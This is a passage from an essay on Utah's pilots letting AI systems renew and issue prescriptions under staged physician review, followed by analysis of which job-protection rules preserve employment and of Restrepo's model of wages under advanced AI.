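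The first medical pilot, early in 2026, let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a doctor had already written. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused to stop the pilot, as KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for physician oversight, but doctors' organizations, though powerful, couldn't veto the change.

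They did get more say afterward. The AI office now discusses proposals with a working group from the medical board, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office has also slowed Doctronic's progress toward lighter review by requiring it to fill 250 prescriptions under full review in each group of medications, instead of 250 in total.

In October 2026 Utah expanded AI prescribing from renewals to new prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne can pay $4.99 for a subscription to an app from Nolla Health and upload photos of their face. The AI system then chooses from a short list of creams and gels, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system can't prescribe pills, and severe cases go to a clinician.

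ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of decreasing human review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For about the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The state describes somewhat different requirements, with two physicians approving each prescription in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second, and a monthly check of at least 10% of cases in the third.

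The system moves to the second stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its decisions and it never misses a case that it should have refused. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, so it may well pass. A serious failure would bring back full human review.

Throughout the pilot, every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and patients can still sue for malpractice. Federal law may limit how far the idea spreads. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that a state can't waive federal rules, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval. The AI office's policy is that "nothing is excluded forever", but it requires more evidence where mistakes would do more harm.

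### How many people a signature needs

Utah's rules keep a doctor responsible for each prescription while greatly reducing the doctor's work. The table below uses the state's version of the stages. It assumes an ordinary acne appointment takes a doctor 10 minutes, checking an AI prescription takes 2 minutes, and 5% of patients still need a full appointment.

| Arrangement | Physician minutes per patient | Patients per physician-hour |
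|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appointment | 10 | 6 |
| Two physicians approve each prescription | 4.5 | 13 |
| One physician reviews each afterward | 2.5 | 24 |
| One physician reviews 10% | 0.7 | 86 |

By the last stage, one physician could be responsible for 14 times as many patients as before, so demand for acne treatment would have to grow 14-fold to keep physicians' hours on acne the same. Cheap, instant prescriptions will attract new patients, but probably not enough for demand to grow that much.

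The effect on dermatologists would be small at first. If they spend a tenth of their time on mild acne, the pilot's last stage would free about 9% of their total time, which they could spend on patients with more serious conditions who are already waiting. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, expects similar systems to work for urinary tract infections and flu. Moving half of a doctor's work to the same arrangement would free about 46% of the doctor's time, and there might not be enough waiting patients to fill it.

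Rules that specify how many people must be present protect jobs better than rules that require a signature.

| Rule | Example | Effect on the number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A named person is responsible | Utah prescriptions | Weak, since one person can cover many cases |
| AI may not provide the service | State bans on AI therapy | Stronger, unless clients turn to general chatbots |
| One person per machine | California's rule on driverless tractors | Strong while each machine does the same amount of work |
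| A minimum number of staff per client | Japanese nursing homes | Strongest, since jobs grow with the number of clients |

Limits on class size protect teachers' jobs much as a staffing rule would. Even if AI explains fractions better and grades all the homework, a school still needs adults to look after the children, and those limits determine how many. A legislature could raise them to save money, so these jobs depend on what parents and voters will accept. Judges are protected mostly because court decisions need a judge's signature. AI could draft decisions for a judge to check, and courts with long backlogs might keep every judge and hear more cases. The clerks who now prepare those drafts have no comparable protection.

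Audiences want human performers, and people still watch human chess players decades after computers surpassed them. But a recording lets one singer reach millions of listeners, so even a strong preference for human singers may support very few of them. Live performance supports more jobs because each show needs its own performers.

The occupations that Americans would keep off limits could still include many jobs. Home health and personal care aides alone hold roughly four million, about one American job in 40. If the public's objection to automated caregiving covers these aides, it protects far more of them than it does clergy or athletes. But their pay is low and governments fund much of their work, so budgets could matter more than public opinion.

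### What these jobs might pay

In *We Won’t be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) studies what happens to pay if computers can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. In his model, the economy can't keep growing without more of certain work, such as producing energy and food, so computers end up doing all of it. Other work, such as hospitality, the arts and judging, can stay at its present scale while the economy grows, and Restrepo thinks people may keep some of it.

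An employer won't pay a person more than the computing power to replace them would cost, which limits pay for the work that people keep. If replacing a judge would take $200,000 of computing power a year, a judge can earn up to $200,000. In Restrepo's model, this limit eventually stops rising, so the economy could then become ten times larger without the judge's pay rising above $200,000.

Labor's share of national income shrinks toward zero for the same reason. If all human work is worth as much as one unit of computing power and the economy has 99 such units, workers receive at most 1% of income. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AI, as long as human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Pay in a single occupation could fall, however. If AI improves in sudden jumps, people whose work it can't yet do may earn unusually high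 pay for a time, then lose it when AI can do the last of their tasks.

Restrepo's conclusion depends on his answer to the "human touch" objection. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and he doubts that people would insist on a human. He thinks enough computing power can make up for whatever a machine lacks. That is plausible for much of medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but much less so where customers are paying partly for a human. No amount of computing power can turn a machine into a human sprinter, and a believer may think that only a person can hear a confession. Such work can't be replaced at any price, so the ceiling set by the cost of replacement disappears. Friis and Riley's 12% suggests that this category is more than a few odd cases, although their respondents risked nothing by refusing.

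Without the ceiling, rising incomes could greatly raise pay for human work. Suppose 5% of workers have jobs in which customers insist on a person, and people spend 5% of national income on these workers' services. If national income grows tenfold while the share spent on these services and the number of workers stay the same, each worker would earn ten times as much. If people spend a larger share as they get richer, as they have on health care, pay would rise even more.

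That calculation assumes that nobody else enters these occupations. If AI took every other job and all workers moved into the protected ones, 20 times as many workers would share ten times as much money, so each would earn half as much as before. If people raised their spending on human work to 20% of income, each worker would earn twice as much as before. Pay therefore depends on whether demand for human company and care grows faster than the number of people who have no other work.

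Pay in these jobs also depends on who receives the income from AI. If it goes to the few people who own the computers, demand for human therapists and teachers could be limited, because each owner needs only so many. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Either would raise pay in these jobs, because more households could afford a human therapist and fewer people would need to become one.
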